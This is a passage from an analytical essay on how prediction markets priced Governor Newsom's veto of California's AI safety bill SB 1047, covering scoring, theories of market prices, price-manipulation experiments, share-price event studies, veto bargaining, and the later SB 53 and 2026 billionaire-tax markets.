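a fifth of the score of someone who never moved from 85%.

That forecaster may still have reasoned well. If 85% of bills like SB 1047 become law, a person who always forecasts 85% will score 0.72 on about one bill in seven. The scores show who came closest on this bill, but one veto is very little evidence of whether Nanda's method was better than the market's.

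To see how little, compare the probabilities the two forecasts gave to what happened. Nanda gave the veto 80% and Polymarket gave it 54%, so the veto favours his forecast by

0.80 / 0.54 ≈ 1.5 to 1.

After the veto, someone who had thought the market's forecast and Nanda's equally credible should give Nanda's a 60% chance of being the better one. If Newsom had signed, the result would have favoured the market's forecast by 2.3 to 1 (0.46 / 0.20).

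More cases would settle it, but it takes a lot of them. Imagine a series of bills on which one forecaster always puts a veto at 80% and another always at 54%, and suppose that 80% is right. Twenty bills should then produce about 16 vetoes and 4 laws, and the evidence for the first forecaster multiplies up to

(0.80 / 0.54)¹⁶ × (0.20 / 0.46)⁴ ≈ 19 to 1.

With average luck, it takes about twenty comparable bills to reach odds of 20 to 1. If only 14 of the 20 ended in a veto, which would not be unusual, the odds would be less than 2 to 1.

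Ball's claim about the period after Dreamforce is even harder to test. The veto favors a forecast of 95% over one of 80% by only 1.2 to 1. If 95% was right, reaching 20 to 1 would take about 32 bills on which a governor had given a similar hint, and no governor hints about that many in a term.

The outcome is more useful for comparing Polymarket's forecasts with the 15% base rate. Polymarket's early forecast made a veto 3.6 times as likely as the base rate did, and its later forecast made it 5.3 times as likely. The veto therefore supports the traders who thought SB 1047 was no ordinary bill, but a ratio of 3.6 is only about as strong as the evidence they took from Newsom's remarks in a single afternoon.

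### Whose opinion the price reflected

The outcome is little help in judging whether the market mispriced the veto, so the remaining way to find an error is to look for something that could have kept the price from matching what informed traders believed.

The economist Charles Manski showed in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2005) that a gap can open even when everybody trades sensibly. In his model, each trader cares only about expected profit and stakes a whole budget on whichever side looks underpriced. Every Yes share needs a matching No share. At a price of 46 cents, 100 Yes shares cost $46 and the matching No shares cost $54, so the market balances when 46% of the money is on Yes. The price then shows only that 46% of the money belongs to people who put the bill's chances above 46%.

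Their average belief could be almost anything. At one extreme, the No side is certain of a veto and the Yes side puts the bill's chances barely above 46%, which makes the average

0.54 × 0 + 0.46 × 46 ≈ 21%.

At the other extreme, Yes buyers are certain the bill will become law, No buyers put the chance just below 46%, and the average belief is 71%. By the same calculation, a price of 20% is consistent with an average belief anywhere from 4% to 36%.

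Manski's model could reconcile Ball's view with the price. Suppose traders with four fifths of the money put the bill's chances of being signed at 5%, and the rest, who haven't thought hard about Newsom, put them at 50%. The price would be 20%. The first group considers the veto close to obvious but can't push the price any lower, because they have already spent all their money on No. This would also explain why the market still seemed to offer an easy profit.

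This depends on people betting everything they have, which few would do at such odds. Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied to an earlier version of Manski's paper by modelling traders who limit their risk. Kelly bettors are one such case, and with them the price in the example would be the wealth-weighted average:

0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 50 = 14%.

In *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) also tested other assumptions about traders' attitudes to risk. When beliefs were spread over a range of ten points, the price was typically within one point of the average belief, and the gap generally stayed very small for prices between 20 and 80 cents. Manski's assumptions consistently gave the largest errors.

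SB 1047 was a harder case than most of those Wolfers and Zitzewitz consider, because its traders may have formed two camps. They warn that their reassuring result may not hold when beliefs are widely spread, especially in two clusters. The previous section imagined a market with 54% of the money at an 80% chance of a veto and 46% of it at 15%. If the traders are Kelly bettors, the bill's price is 50%. If they stake all they have, it is 46%. Even with this much disagreement, the two prices differ by only four points, partly because the camps are about equally rich and their average belief is near 50%.

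The economics blog Marginal Revolution had already questioned whether any of this mattered to forecasters. *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) objected that nobody had claimed the price was the average belief, only that it predicts events well, and that Manski had not shown that any other way of combining people's information predicts them better. The distinction also applies to Ball, who was complaining about a poor forecast. The price could have matched its traders' average belief perfectly and still have been a poor forecast if most of them misunderstood Newsom.

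### The emotional hedge

Wolfers and Zitzewitz assume that traders have no stake in the event beyond their bets. But at least one large trader on SB 1047 had such a stake, the one who put the chance of a veto at about 60% and called his No position largely an emotional hedge.

Suppose that the hedge tripled his bet, so that he staked as large a share of his money as someone who believed 80%. If he had held a tenth of the money in the market, the wealth-weighted average would have moved by

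0.1 × (80 − 60) = 2 points

towards a veto. Hedgers with 30% of the money would have moved it by six.

These sums weaken the hedge as an explanation for the market's error, because the hedge pushed the price towards a veto. Without it, Manifold's traders would have given the bill a slightly better chance and scored slightly worse. Hedging could explain why the price of a veto was too low only if people had hedged in the opposite direction, such as investors who feared the bill and bought Yes to offset their losses if it became law. Perhaps a few did, but a contract with $554,000 of turnover was too small for any large company to insure itself against a state law.

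Wishful thinking is more likely to have caused an error in that direction. Rasooly and Rozzi cite an informal survey in which most Manifold users said they belonged to or were interested in the rationalist movement, and many said the same of effective altruism. Both communities included many of the bill's supporters. If those users let their hopes influence their bets, they made the bill look more likely to survive. But the biggest No holders came from the same communities, so supporting the bill didn't stop people from betting against it.

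Ball's jibe about intelligence doesn't fit Manifold's record well. Rasooly and Rozzi report that about 40% of the events the site priced at 40% had come true, and that its markets beat the traditional prediction markets in a comparison of forecasts for the 2022 midterm elections. Its scores were slightly worse than those of Metaculus. Play money seems to have been enough to motivate many users, one of whom described success on the site as "somewhat of a badge of honour". But users also responded to changes in what mana was worth. When Manifold announced that it would cut mana's donation value by 90%, the number of gifts to the most popular charity rose more than a hundredfold within a week. By September, the lower rate had applied for four months.

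### How long can a wrong price last?

Ball's other explanation was too little trading. In a busy market, a mistaken price should attract people who profit by correcting it. Rasooly and Rozzi tested how well this works by creating the mistakes themselves. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they chose 817 Manifold markets and randomly picked one of three actions for each: buying enough Yes to raise the price by five points, buying enough No to lower it by five, or doing nothing. Since the choice was random, any later difference in prices between the three groups was due to their trades.

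The two groups of manipulated markets started ten points apart. The gap was still about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days, and 5.6 after 60 days. Earlier research had mostly found that manipulated prices quickly return to their previous levels.

The economists' model explains the slow recovery in two ways. First, a cautious trader who sees a price five points too high bets only a little against it. In a simulation with eleven traders, the price recovered only about 40% of the way. Second, traders may treat the price as information. When it rises from 50% to 55%, they may suppose that someone else knows something. If everyone adopts the market price as their own estimate, it never recovers.

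That second mechanism could have mattered for SB 1047, since most traders knew little about Newsom's thinking and had good reason to take the price seriously. Once the price was near 50%, traders could have taken it as evidence that 50% was about right.

Other features of the market made errors easier to correct. Prices in the experiment recovered faster in markets with more traders, as the table shows for the first week.

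| Type of market | Share of the shock gone after a week |
|---|---|
| All markets | 25% |
| Fewer traders than the median | 17% |
| At least the median number of traders | 33% |
| Top quarter by number of traders | 37% |
| Same question also on Metaculus | 47% |

SB 1047 had a Metaculus question, and the cash-prize version of its main Manifold market alone had more than 100 traders, compared with an average of 27 per market in the experiment. The result for markets with a matching Metaculus question is the least certain in the table, because fewer than a tenth of the 817 markets had one. If that result's 47% reversal applied here, a careless purchase that pushed the price five points too high on 10 September would have left an error of about 2.7 points a week later.

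It isn't clear that real money helped prices recover. Rasooly and Rozzi pushed prices in 110 sweepcash markets by four points each, and these also recovered only in part over the six days with complete data. They seemed to recover faster than in the main experiment, but the sample was too small to be sure.

Rasooly and Rozzi's first experiment excluded questions due to close within 30 days, and their second excluded those due to close within 14. SB 1047 would have been excluded from both by 17 September, when Newsom had 13 days left. A trader who corrects a price that close to the deadline is paid almost at once, so errors probably shrink faster. The experiments' price shocks were also small, and Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that a much larger one would look less believable and fade sooner.

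If Ball's 95% estimate was right, the price after Dreamforce was 15 points too high, and it stayed or returned there while the whole industry was watching Newsom. Nobody has produced evidence of manipulation, and a stray trade doesn't explain an error of that size. Thin trading could easily have put the price off by a few points. A larger error would have required most traders to misread Newsom in the same way, and that is hard to argue when they moved the price 26 points towards a veto on the day he spoke.

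### What share prices can add

After the veto, a trader commenting under Manifold's main market wondered whether Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train large AI models, would get "a noticeable boost" the next morning. As on 17 September, Mowshowitz found no substantial movement in technology shares on Monday 30 September, the first trading day after the veto.

He put most weight on Nvidia's share price when judging whether the bill had threatened the industry. One could argue that Google and Microsoft would gain from rules that bound only a handful of large companies, or that Meta's shareholders would welcome an excuse to stop giving models away, but anything that badly slowed AI development would reduce Nvidia's sales. He concluded that the share prices were incompatible with a substantial effect on AI as a whole.

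The dispute with Ball grew out of this argument. Some people objected that everyone had expected the veto, so share prices already reflected it when it came. Mowshowitz replied with his "Free Money" question.

Both sides were arguing about a single equation. Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2011), in *How Prediction Markets Can Save Event Studies*, write it as

effect of the event on a share = change in the share price / change in the event's probability.

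On the afternoon of the 2004 presidential election, for example, leaked exit polls lowered George W. Bush's chances on a prediction market by about 30 percentage points, and the S&P 500 fell by about 0.7%. Dividing 0.7 by 0.30 suggests that a Bush defeat would have lowered the index by about 2.3%. Without a prediction market, a researcher has to guess the probability beforehand and choose when to start and stop measuring. For the 2004 election, reasonable-looking choices produced estimates from −7.5% to +12.8%.

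The equation shows why we can't infer from flat share prices whether investors expected the veto. Nvidia's flat price on Monday is consistent with either a harmless bill that might have become law or a damaging bill that everybody knew would be vetoed. Mowshowitz had to use Polymarket's change in probability to decide between these explanations, so his conclusion about the industry is only as reliable as the prices Ball was criticizing.

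Ball's view does not help the bill's opponents, however. If the veto became obvious on 17 September, the bill's chances fell that day from 46% to perhaps 5%, a drop of 41 points instead of 26. If the bill was a serious threat to Nvidia, the company's share price should then have reacted more clearly that day. Opponents could argue that investors, like Ball, had expected a veto since the summer, in which case the news did not reach the market on any single day.

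The larger problem is that share prices are noisy. ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 9/30/2024* (2024) reported that the S&P 500 rose 0.4% on 30 September, after Japanese shares had tumbled and Chinese shares had soared. Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* gives the share price moves of three large technology companies. The last two columns show what the bill would have cost each company if the veto had caused the whole difference between its move and the index's.

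| Company | Change on 30 September | Compared with the S&P 500 | Implied cost if the bill's chances fell from 20% to 0 | If they fell from 5% to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | +1.2% | +0.8 points | 4% | 16% |
| Meta | +0.9% | +0.5 points | 2.5% | 10% |
| Amazon | −0.9% | −1.3 points | −6.5% | −26% |

SB 1047 would not plausibly have made Amazon 26% more valuable. These shares moved for other reasons, and dividing those moves by a small change in probability magnifies them. Mowshowitz noted that Nvidia investors were also worried about damage at Spruce Pine, a North Carolina source of the quartz that chipmakers depend on. Bad news from there could have hidden a small gain from the veto.

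The 17th is a somewhat better test because the probability changed more, but it was no quieter for the markets. ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 9/16/2024* (2024) described investors as awaiting the most anticipated Federal Reserve meeting in years, with an interest rate decision due on the 18th. If Newsom spoke after 1 pm in San Francisco, regular trading in New York had already ended, and shares could not respond fully until the 18th, the day of the Fed's decision. Nvidia fell 1.9% that day, according to the trading app Webull, which put the company's market value at $2.78 trillion.

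A move of that size gives a sense of what the test could detect. For a 26-point fall in the bill's chances to lift Nvidia by 1.9%, enactment would have had to cost it

1.9 / 0.26 ≈ 7%

of its value, or about $200 billion. Had the bill threatened to cripple American AI, as some opponents said, a loss on that scale would have been plausible, and Mowshowitz's comparison is fair evidence against them. A cost of $10 billion would have been lost in the noise. OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-ups that opponents said they were protecting had no publicly traded shares to check.

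The test would be sharper if it matched share and prediction prices every half hour, as Snowberg and colleagues did, because other news would have less time to interfere. If Nvidia typically moves 2% in a trading day of six and a half hours, it moves about 2 / √13 ≈ 0.6% in half an hour. Polymarket's public trading records should show when the bill's price fell on 17 September. If it fell quickly while the New York market was open, a researcher could look for an effect less than a third as large as the smallest one that daily prices would reveal.

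## What can a market price reveal about one governor's intention?

A price of 46% on SB 1047 fits two situations. Newsom might still have been undecided, in which case traders were forecasting how he would respond to several more weeks of letters, calls and meetings. Or he might have decided in August and told only a few aides, and traders were guessing what he had decided.

### Undecided, or decided and silent

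The Brier score can measure what an aide's knowledge would have been worth. If a trader's forecasts of 46% come true 46% of the time, the expected score on each is

0.46 × 0.54 ≈ 0.25.

If Newsom had already decided, an aide who knew the decision could score a perfect 0. If he was undecided and there really was a 46% chance he would let the bill become law, the aide could do no better than the traders. If there was an even chance that he had decided, the aide's expected score would be about 0.12. In that case, half of the traders' expected error would come from not knowing what the aide knows, and half from the possibility that Newsom hadn't decided yet.

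Even while a governor is still undecided, people who have worked with him for years may know what he will decide. Ball, for example, could forecast a veto in August whether or not Newsom had already decided on one.

Which news should move the price also depends on whether the governor has decided. A letter from film stars can change the outcome only while he is undecided. After that, traders should look for accidental disclosures and preparations, such as his staff recruiting experts for an alternative plan.

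The evidence suggests that in mid-September Newsom was still open to persuasion but leaning towards a veto. His account of standing backstage to hear two people argue about the bill is better evidence of that openness than his statement that he hadn't decided, because it describes something he did.

Newsom had probably decided by the last days of September and was keeping quiet. When he announced the veto, he also named three academics, Fei-Fei Li, Tino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to help the state develop rules for generative AI. According to Mowshowitz, he also ordered state agencies to expand their assessments of catastrophic risk. His staff could hardly have arranged all this on a Sunday morning. They might have prepared the expert group for either outcome, but the choice of Li, one of the bill's best-known opponents, fits a veto better. On 18 September, a price near 20% would therefore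 have been mostly a forecast of what Newsom would decide, but by the 28th it would have been mostly a guess about a decision he had probably already made.

### Polling voters, guessing at a governor

An election also depends on undeclared intentions, but it involves millions of voters, and many of them will tell a pollster how they plan to vote. A random sample of 1,000 people usually gives the true split to within about three percentage points.

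In November 2026, Californians voted on Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth. A week earlier, Political Wire's *Majority Now Oppose California Billionaire’s Tax* (2026) had reported a poll with 52% of voters against it. The final vote against it was 52.8%, according to Hwang's *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked* (2026). Earlier polls were further from the result. A late September poll, covered in Political Wire's *Voters Back a Billionaire Tax, but Falls Short of Majority* (2026), had the tax ahead by 48% to 38%, with 14% undecided. Opinion evidently changed during the campaign, but anyone could track the change by taking another poll.

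Nobody could poll Newsom. Traders could only combine their guesses about him, and how much that helps depends on why the guesses are wrong. Take the correct forecast to be the one that a person who knew Newsom's thinking would make. Part of each trader's error is their own, because they misremember a vote count or trust a bad source. Another part is common to everybody, because they have all misunderstood the same man. The typical error of the average is

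√(shared error² + individual error² / number of traders).

If traders shared an error of 15 points and each also had an individual error of 20 points (both figures are invented), 25 traders together would miss by about 15.5 points. Polymarket's 519 traders would miss by 15.0, so the extra 494 people would reduce the error by half a point.

Traders could easily have made the same errors, because they read the same interviews and knew the same 15% veto rate. Some treated the price itself as evidence. In *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, one participant accepted that 15% might be too low for this bill but had seen no evidence of it "apart from this Manifold question". Loyalty could also have led traders to the same errors. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, said on the Lawfare podcast that support for SB 1047 had become a "litmus test" for membership of the AI safety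 community, to which many of Manifold's traders belonged.

Polls can also share errors, such as when one side's supporters are less willing to answer. Pollsters can see such an error once the votes are counted and correct for it next time, but traders can learn little from one veto about how to correct their own errors.

### What is a governor's remark worth?

Newsom had no reason to care about the price on Polymarket. He was talking to donors, legislators, unions and reporters, so traders had to consider what he wanted from those people when interpreting his remarks.

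Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and isn't bound by it, and listeners can't check it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that cheap talk can still be informative, but only to the extent that speaker and listener want similar things.

Their model fits a governor who hopes for concessions. Suppose Wiener has to soften the bill by between 0 and 10 points to satisfy Newsom. Every amount in that range is equally likely, and only Newsom knows how much is needed. Wiener wants to soften the bill by exactly that amount, while Newsom would like one point more. Each man's loss grows with the square of the gap between the actual change and the one he prefers.

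Newsom can't credibly name an exact figure, because Wiener would expect him to have inflated it. At best he can say whether his objections are minor (he needs less than 3 points) or serious (he needs more). Wiener then picks the middle of the range, which is 1.5 points for minor objections and 6.5 for serious ones. If Newsom needs exactly 3 points, he would like to get 4, which is equally far from both answers. If he needs less than 3, he does better by calling his objections minor, and if he needs more, by calling them serious, so he has no reason to lie.

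In this example, "serious" covers seven tenths of the possibilities and "minor" covers three tenths, so Wiener learns less from hearing "serious" than from hearing "minor". If Newsom wanted 2.5 points more than Wiener would willingly give, Wiener could learn nothing from anything Newsom said.

Charles Cameron's *Veto Bargaining* (2000), a study of US presidents, analyzes the threat of a veto. In the simplest version of the theory, vetoes happen only when the legislature misjudges what the president will accept. If it knew exactly, it would write the strictest bill he would sign.

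Put the strictness of an AI law on a scale from 0, meaning no law, to 10. A tolerant governor would ideally like a 4 and will sign anything up to 8, since an 8 is no further from a 4 than having no law is. A wary governor would like a 2 and will sign anything up to 4. Say the bill's author values every point of strictness equally and thinks there is a 60% chance that the governor is tolerant. Sending a 4 guarantees 4 points. Sending an 8 yields

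0.60 × 8 = 4.8 points on average,

so the author sends the 8 and accepts a 40% risk of a veto.

The tolerant governor would prefer the 4, so before the bill passes he has a reason to sound just like the wary one, and a complaint at that stage has a likelihood ratio near 1. After the legislature adjourns, sounding wary can no longer get him a milder bill, and by 17 September nobody could amend SB 1047. Newsom might still have hoped for a promise of a follow-up bill to fix details, but he had lost his main reason to exaggerate. The same criticism was therefore better evidence of a veto in September than it would have been in June.

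Cameron's theory also raises the question of why Newsom, if he would have signed a milder bill, didn't publicly threaten a veto while the legislature could still write one. His staff may have made the threat privately. He may not have thought much about the bill before it reached him, or he may have disliked every version that Wiener would have accepted. Wiener's decision to press on suggests that he had not heard a firm no, and if the bill's author was unsure, traders had little chance of being certain.

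Officials also use remarks to test reactions. A governor who criticises a bill to see who protests is probably undecided, so the criticism is only moderate evidence of a veto. Traders should therefore watch the response as closely as the remark. If unions had responded to Newsom's Dreamforce remarks by threatening to withdraw their support from him, the price should have risen.

A remark that prepares supporters for bad news is stronger evidence, because it helps a governor who has settled on a veto but not one who plans to sign. If a governor criticises a bill and then signs it, opponents can also quote the criticism back at him. Newsom's remarks at Dreamforce therefore carried some political risk, which is another reason why a fall in the price was justified.

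### The reasons Newsom gave

*SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) opens by saying that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Newsom's objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, not that it would hurt these companies. He wrote that this could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

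Newsom also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model. If the underlying model was large enough, a system doing "the most basic functions" would face the same rules as one that handled sensitive data or critical decisions. He wanted regulation to rest on "empirical evidence and science". But he did not reject state regulation or the idea of acting before a disaster, and he wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted".

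Critics did not believe the first objection, that the bill left small models alone. Less than two weeks earlier, Newsom had worried about a chilling effect on open-source developers, many of them small. The journalist Kelsey Piper asked whether "one single person in the state of California" believed the objection was his real reason, and predicted that he would have vetoed a more comprehensive bill too. Another critic, Michael Cohen, pointed out that Newsom could have told Senator Wiener's office at any time that the bill didn't go far enough. Wiener noted in a statement that the governor faulted the bill both for doing too little and for going too far.

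Newsom's allies did not seem to have agreed on an explanation either. Pelosi thanked him for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia" dominate AI instead of big technology companies. But the policy researcher Miles Brundage pointed out that Newsom had just called the bill's exemption for small models a flaw, though that exemption was how the bill spared small companies.

The two complaints do not strictly contradict each other, because a rule can burden the wrong models and also miss some dangerous ones. The fear about open source can apply even to a bill that covers only large models, since small companies build on the large ones that Meta releases. But Newsom seemed to prefer regulating particular uses of AI, which would put duties on anyone who uses a model in a sensitive field, including the small companies he had wanted to protect. Mowshowitz made this argument at length, and Ball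 was even more worried about where such rules might lead.

Ball was nevertheless the only person Mowshowitz found who took any of Newsom's explanation as genuine. Mowshowitz also describes being corrected by someone, probably Ball, who thought Newsom was sincere only about wanting to regulate AI more in future. That belief is compatible with scepticism about the rest of the explanation, since a governor can invent an excuse for rejecting one bill and sincerely intend to sign another.

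Samuel Hammond, who had called the amended bill reasonable, also took Newsom's request for a broader law at face value. He warned opponents that they would regret rejecting a narrow one. Ball agreed that worse bills were possible but called for less cynicism. Ball also suggested that Newsom had timed the veto to a football game, and Hammond asked why it was cynical to take the governor at his word but not to suggest that.

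Anthropic's Jack Clark responded more diplomatically. He said a thriving AI industry needs safety policies and some way to check that companies follow them, and called it "welcome news" that Newsom agreed. Mowshowitz doubted that Clark was taking the governor literally. Treating a politician's promise as sincere can make it more awkward to break, even if one privately doubts it.

A veto message is part of a negotiation. In Cameron's model of repeated bargaining, a president may veto a bill he finds acceptable because he expects a better one later. The legislature uses his message to judge what he will sign next time, so he has a reason to describe his objections accurately. But a governor also wants to justify his veto to voters, and SB 1047 was popular in polls. He can more easily defend a veto to a bill's supporters by saying the bill doesn't go far enough than by saying the industry asked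 him to stop it.

### Right about the veto, wrong about the reason

A forecaster did not need to know Newsom's reasons to predict the decision. Consider a trader who thinks that pressure from industry and party leaders will matter most with a probability of 40%, sincere worry about innovation with 35%, and public support for the bill with 25%. The trader puts the chance of a veto in these cases at 85%, 90% and 10%. The total is

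0.40 × 85 + 0.35 × 90 + 0.25 × 10 = 68%.

Swapping the first two probabilities still gives a total of 68%, rounded to the nearest percentage point, so the trader can be quite wrong about whether Newsom was giving in to pressure or following his convictions without losing money.

None of these cases includes the objection that Newsom put first. Traders would probably have put a very low price on a market such as "Will Newsom's message say the bill covers too few models?" They could have settled that question by reading the message, but would have had no such document to settle a market on his true reason.

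Newsom's reasons for the veto matter more for predicting his later decisions. The following year, the legislature sent him a milder bill with the same narrow coverage. If industry pressure had decided the veto, this bill should have had a much better chance because companies minded it less, but if Newsom really objected to narrow coverage, it should have failed too.

### SB 53, one year later

After the veto, Newsom set up the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, with Li among its members. In June 2025 the group recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Wiener's new bill, SB 53, tried to turn those recommendations into law, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. The bill required large developers to publish their safety policies and follow them.

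SB 53 did not make companies liable for catastrophic harm. The day after the SB 1047 veto, Ball had written in Hyperdimensional that liability was really the only major provision of that bill to get much public debate. Legislators also removed outside audits from SB 53 before the final votes.

In early September 2025, Ball said he had "roughly 75% confidence" that SB 53 would become law by the end of the month, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. The Assembly had not yet voted, and Newsom would have until mid-October to decide, so Ball must have thought the chance of a signature by the final deadline was at least as high. Still, 75% is lower than the rate at which Newsom signs ordinary bills, which is about 85%. Transformer gave two reasons for doubt. Newsom needed money from the technology industry, and allies such as the investor Ron Conway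 might persuade him that SB 53 was too similar to SB 1047.

According to the Manifold market *Will federal legislation pre-empt CA SB 53 by Nov 2028?*, Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The 75% forecast has a Brier score of 0.06.

A broader market, Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?*, had stood at 47% with 12 traders. That price can't fairly be compared with Ball's forecast, because the saved copy dates from before July, when traders had to estimate both whether the legislature would pass such a bill and whether Newsom would sign it. For example, a 60% chance of passage and a 78% chance of a signature would give 47%. The market resolved Yes on 4 October, and a later copy of the page shows that only 17 people had traded in it by then.

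Newsom's intention was easier to judge in 2025 because the new bill, SB 53, followed the advice of a report he had commissioned. One of the leading opponents of SB 1047 had worked on the report. If Newsom had vetoed SB 53, he would have been rejecting his own experts' advice. The Center for AI Safety gave this and the bill's lighter requirements as reasons to think he was more likely to sign it than he had been to sign SB 1047.

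Newsom's signing of SB 53 also tests the reasons he gave for vetoing SB 1047. SB 53 applied to developers that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as SB 1047. Legislators had also raised the revenue a company needed to count as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, which Transformer concluded exempted all but the biggest companies. A forecaster who took literally Newsom's objection that regulating only the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security" should have expected another veto.

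By signing the new law, Newsom showed that narrow coverage was not enough to make him reject a bill. He could reply that the working group had since supplied the evidence he had asked for, or that he had changed his mind. His other statements were more consistent with his later actions. He had promised to work on further legislation, and he did. Good Judgment Open's *Before 10 October 2026, will a California state or US federal court* (2025) quotes him as saying that the new law "builds public trust".

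### A public intention and an uncertain result

Traders betting on the billionaire tax in 2026 knew that Newsom opposed it, but had to guess whether he would succeed in stopping it. In a January interview with the New York Times, excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NYT* (2026), he vowed to stop the proposal and said he had been working against it behind the scenes. But he couldn't veto a citizen-initiated ballot measure. The healthcare workers' union behind the tax could withdraw it until 25 June, so he had to persuade the union to do so.

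In mid-June, Bloomberg reported that Newsom had assured opponents of a proposed California billionaire tax that it would never reach voters. Bloomberg Government's *California Billionaire Tax Moves Closer to November Ballot* (2026) cites an anonymous source who said Newsom had told an important Democratic donor that he and his allies would negotiate the measure away before the deadline. On Kalshi, a federally regulated US prediction exchange, the price of a contract on the tax appearing on the ballot fell from 88% to 35.5% within a week. CNBC's *Odds that a proposed billionaire tax appears on California ballots plunge* linked the fall to reports of Newsom's efforts to stop the measure.

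The price fell from odds of about 7.3 to 0.55, a likelihood ratio of about 13 in favour of a withdrawal. Traders had given Newsom's remarks about SB 1047 a ratio of only 3.4. Yet the assurance was almost no evidence of a deal, because a governor who wants to keep donors calm will tell them he has the problem under control whether or not he has a deal.

Fortune (2026) reported that the union offered to drop the 5% tax if Newsom backed a 2% version in the legislature, but this wasn't enough to win him over. The deadline passed and the measure went to the voters, after what a Wall Street Journal story excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *WSJ* (2026) called "fruitless efforts" by Newsom and his allies. Traders had been right about what Newsom wanted and how hard he was trying, but they had overestimated his influence over the union.

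The separate price of the tax becoming law also fell. It had been 42 to 44% when supporters announced that they had enough signatures, according to Evans, in *California Billionaire Tax Nears Ballot as Odds Still Lean ‘No’*. It then dropped from 28% to 19% in the three days to 17 June, as Francia (2026), in *California Voters Say Yes, But Prediction Markets Say Not a Chance*, reported. Like the enactment price of SB 1047 before August, it combined two steps: reaching the ballot and winning the vote. If the chance of winning a vote had stayed the same, the fall in the first step should have taken the price from 28% to

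28 × 35.5 / 88 ≈ 11%.

The prices may come from slightly different days. Traders may also have reasoned that a tax popular enough to survive Newsom's efforts would have a better chance with voters.

ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026) described the tax's defeat as a win for Newsom. People who bet against the tax in June because they expected him to keep it off the ballot were wrong about that, but they still collected their winnings in November.
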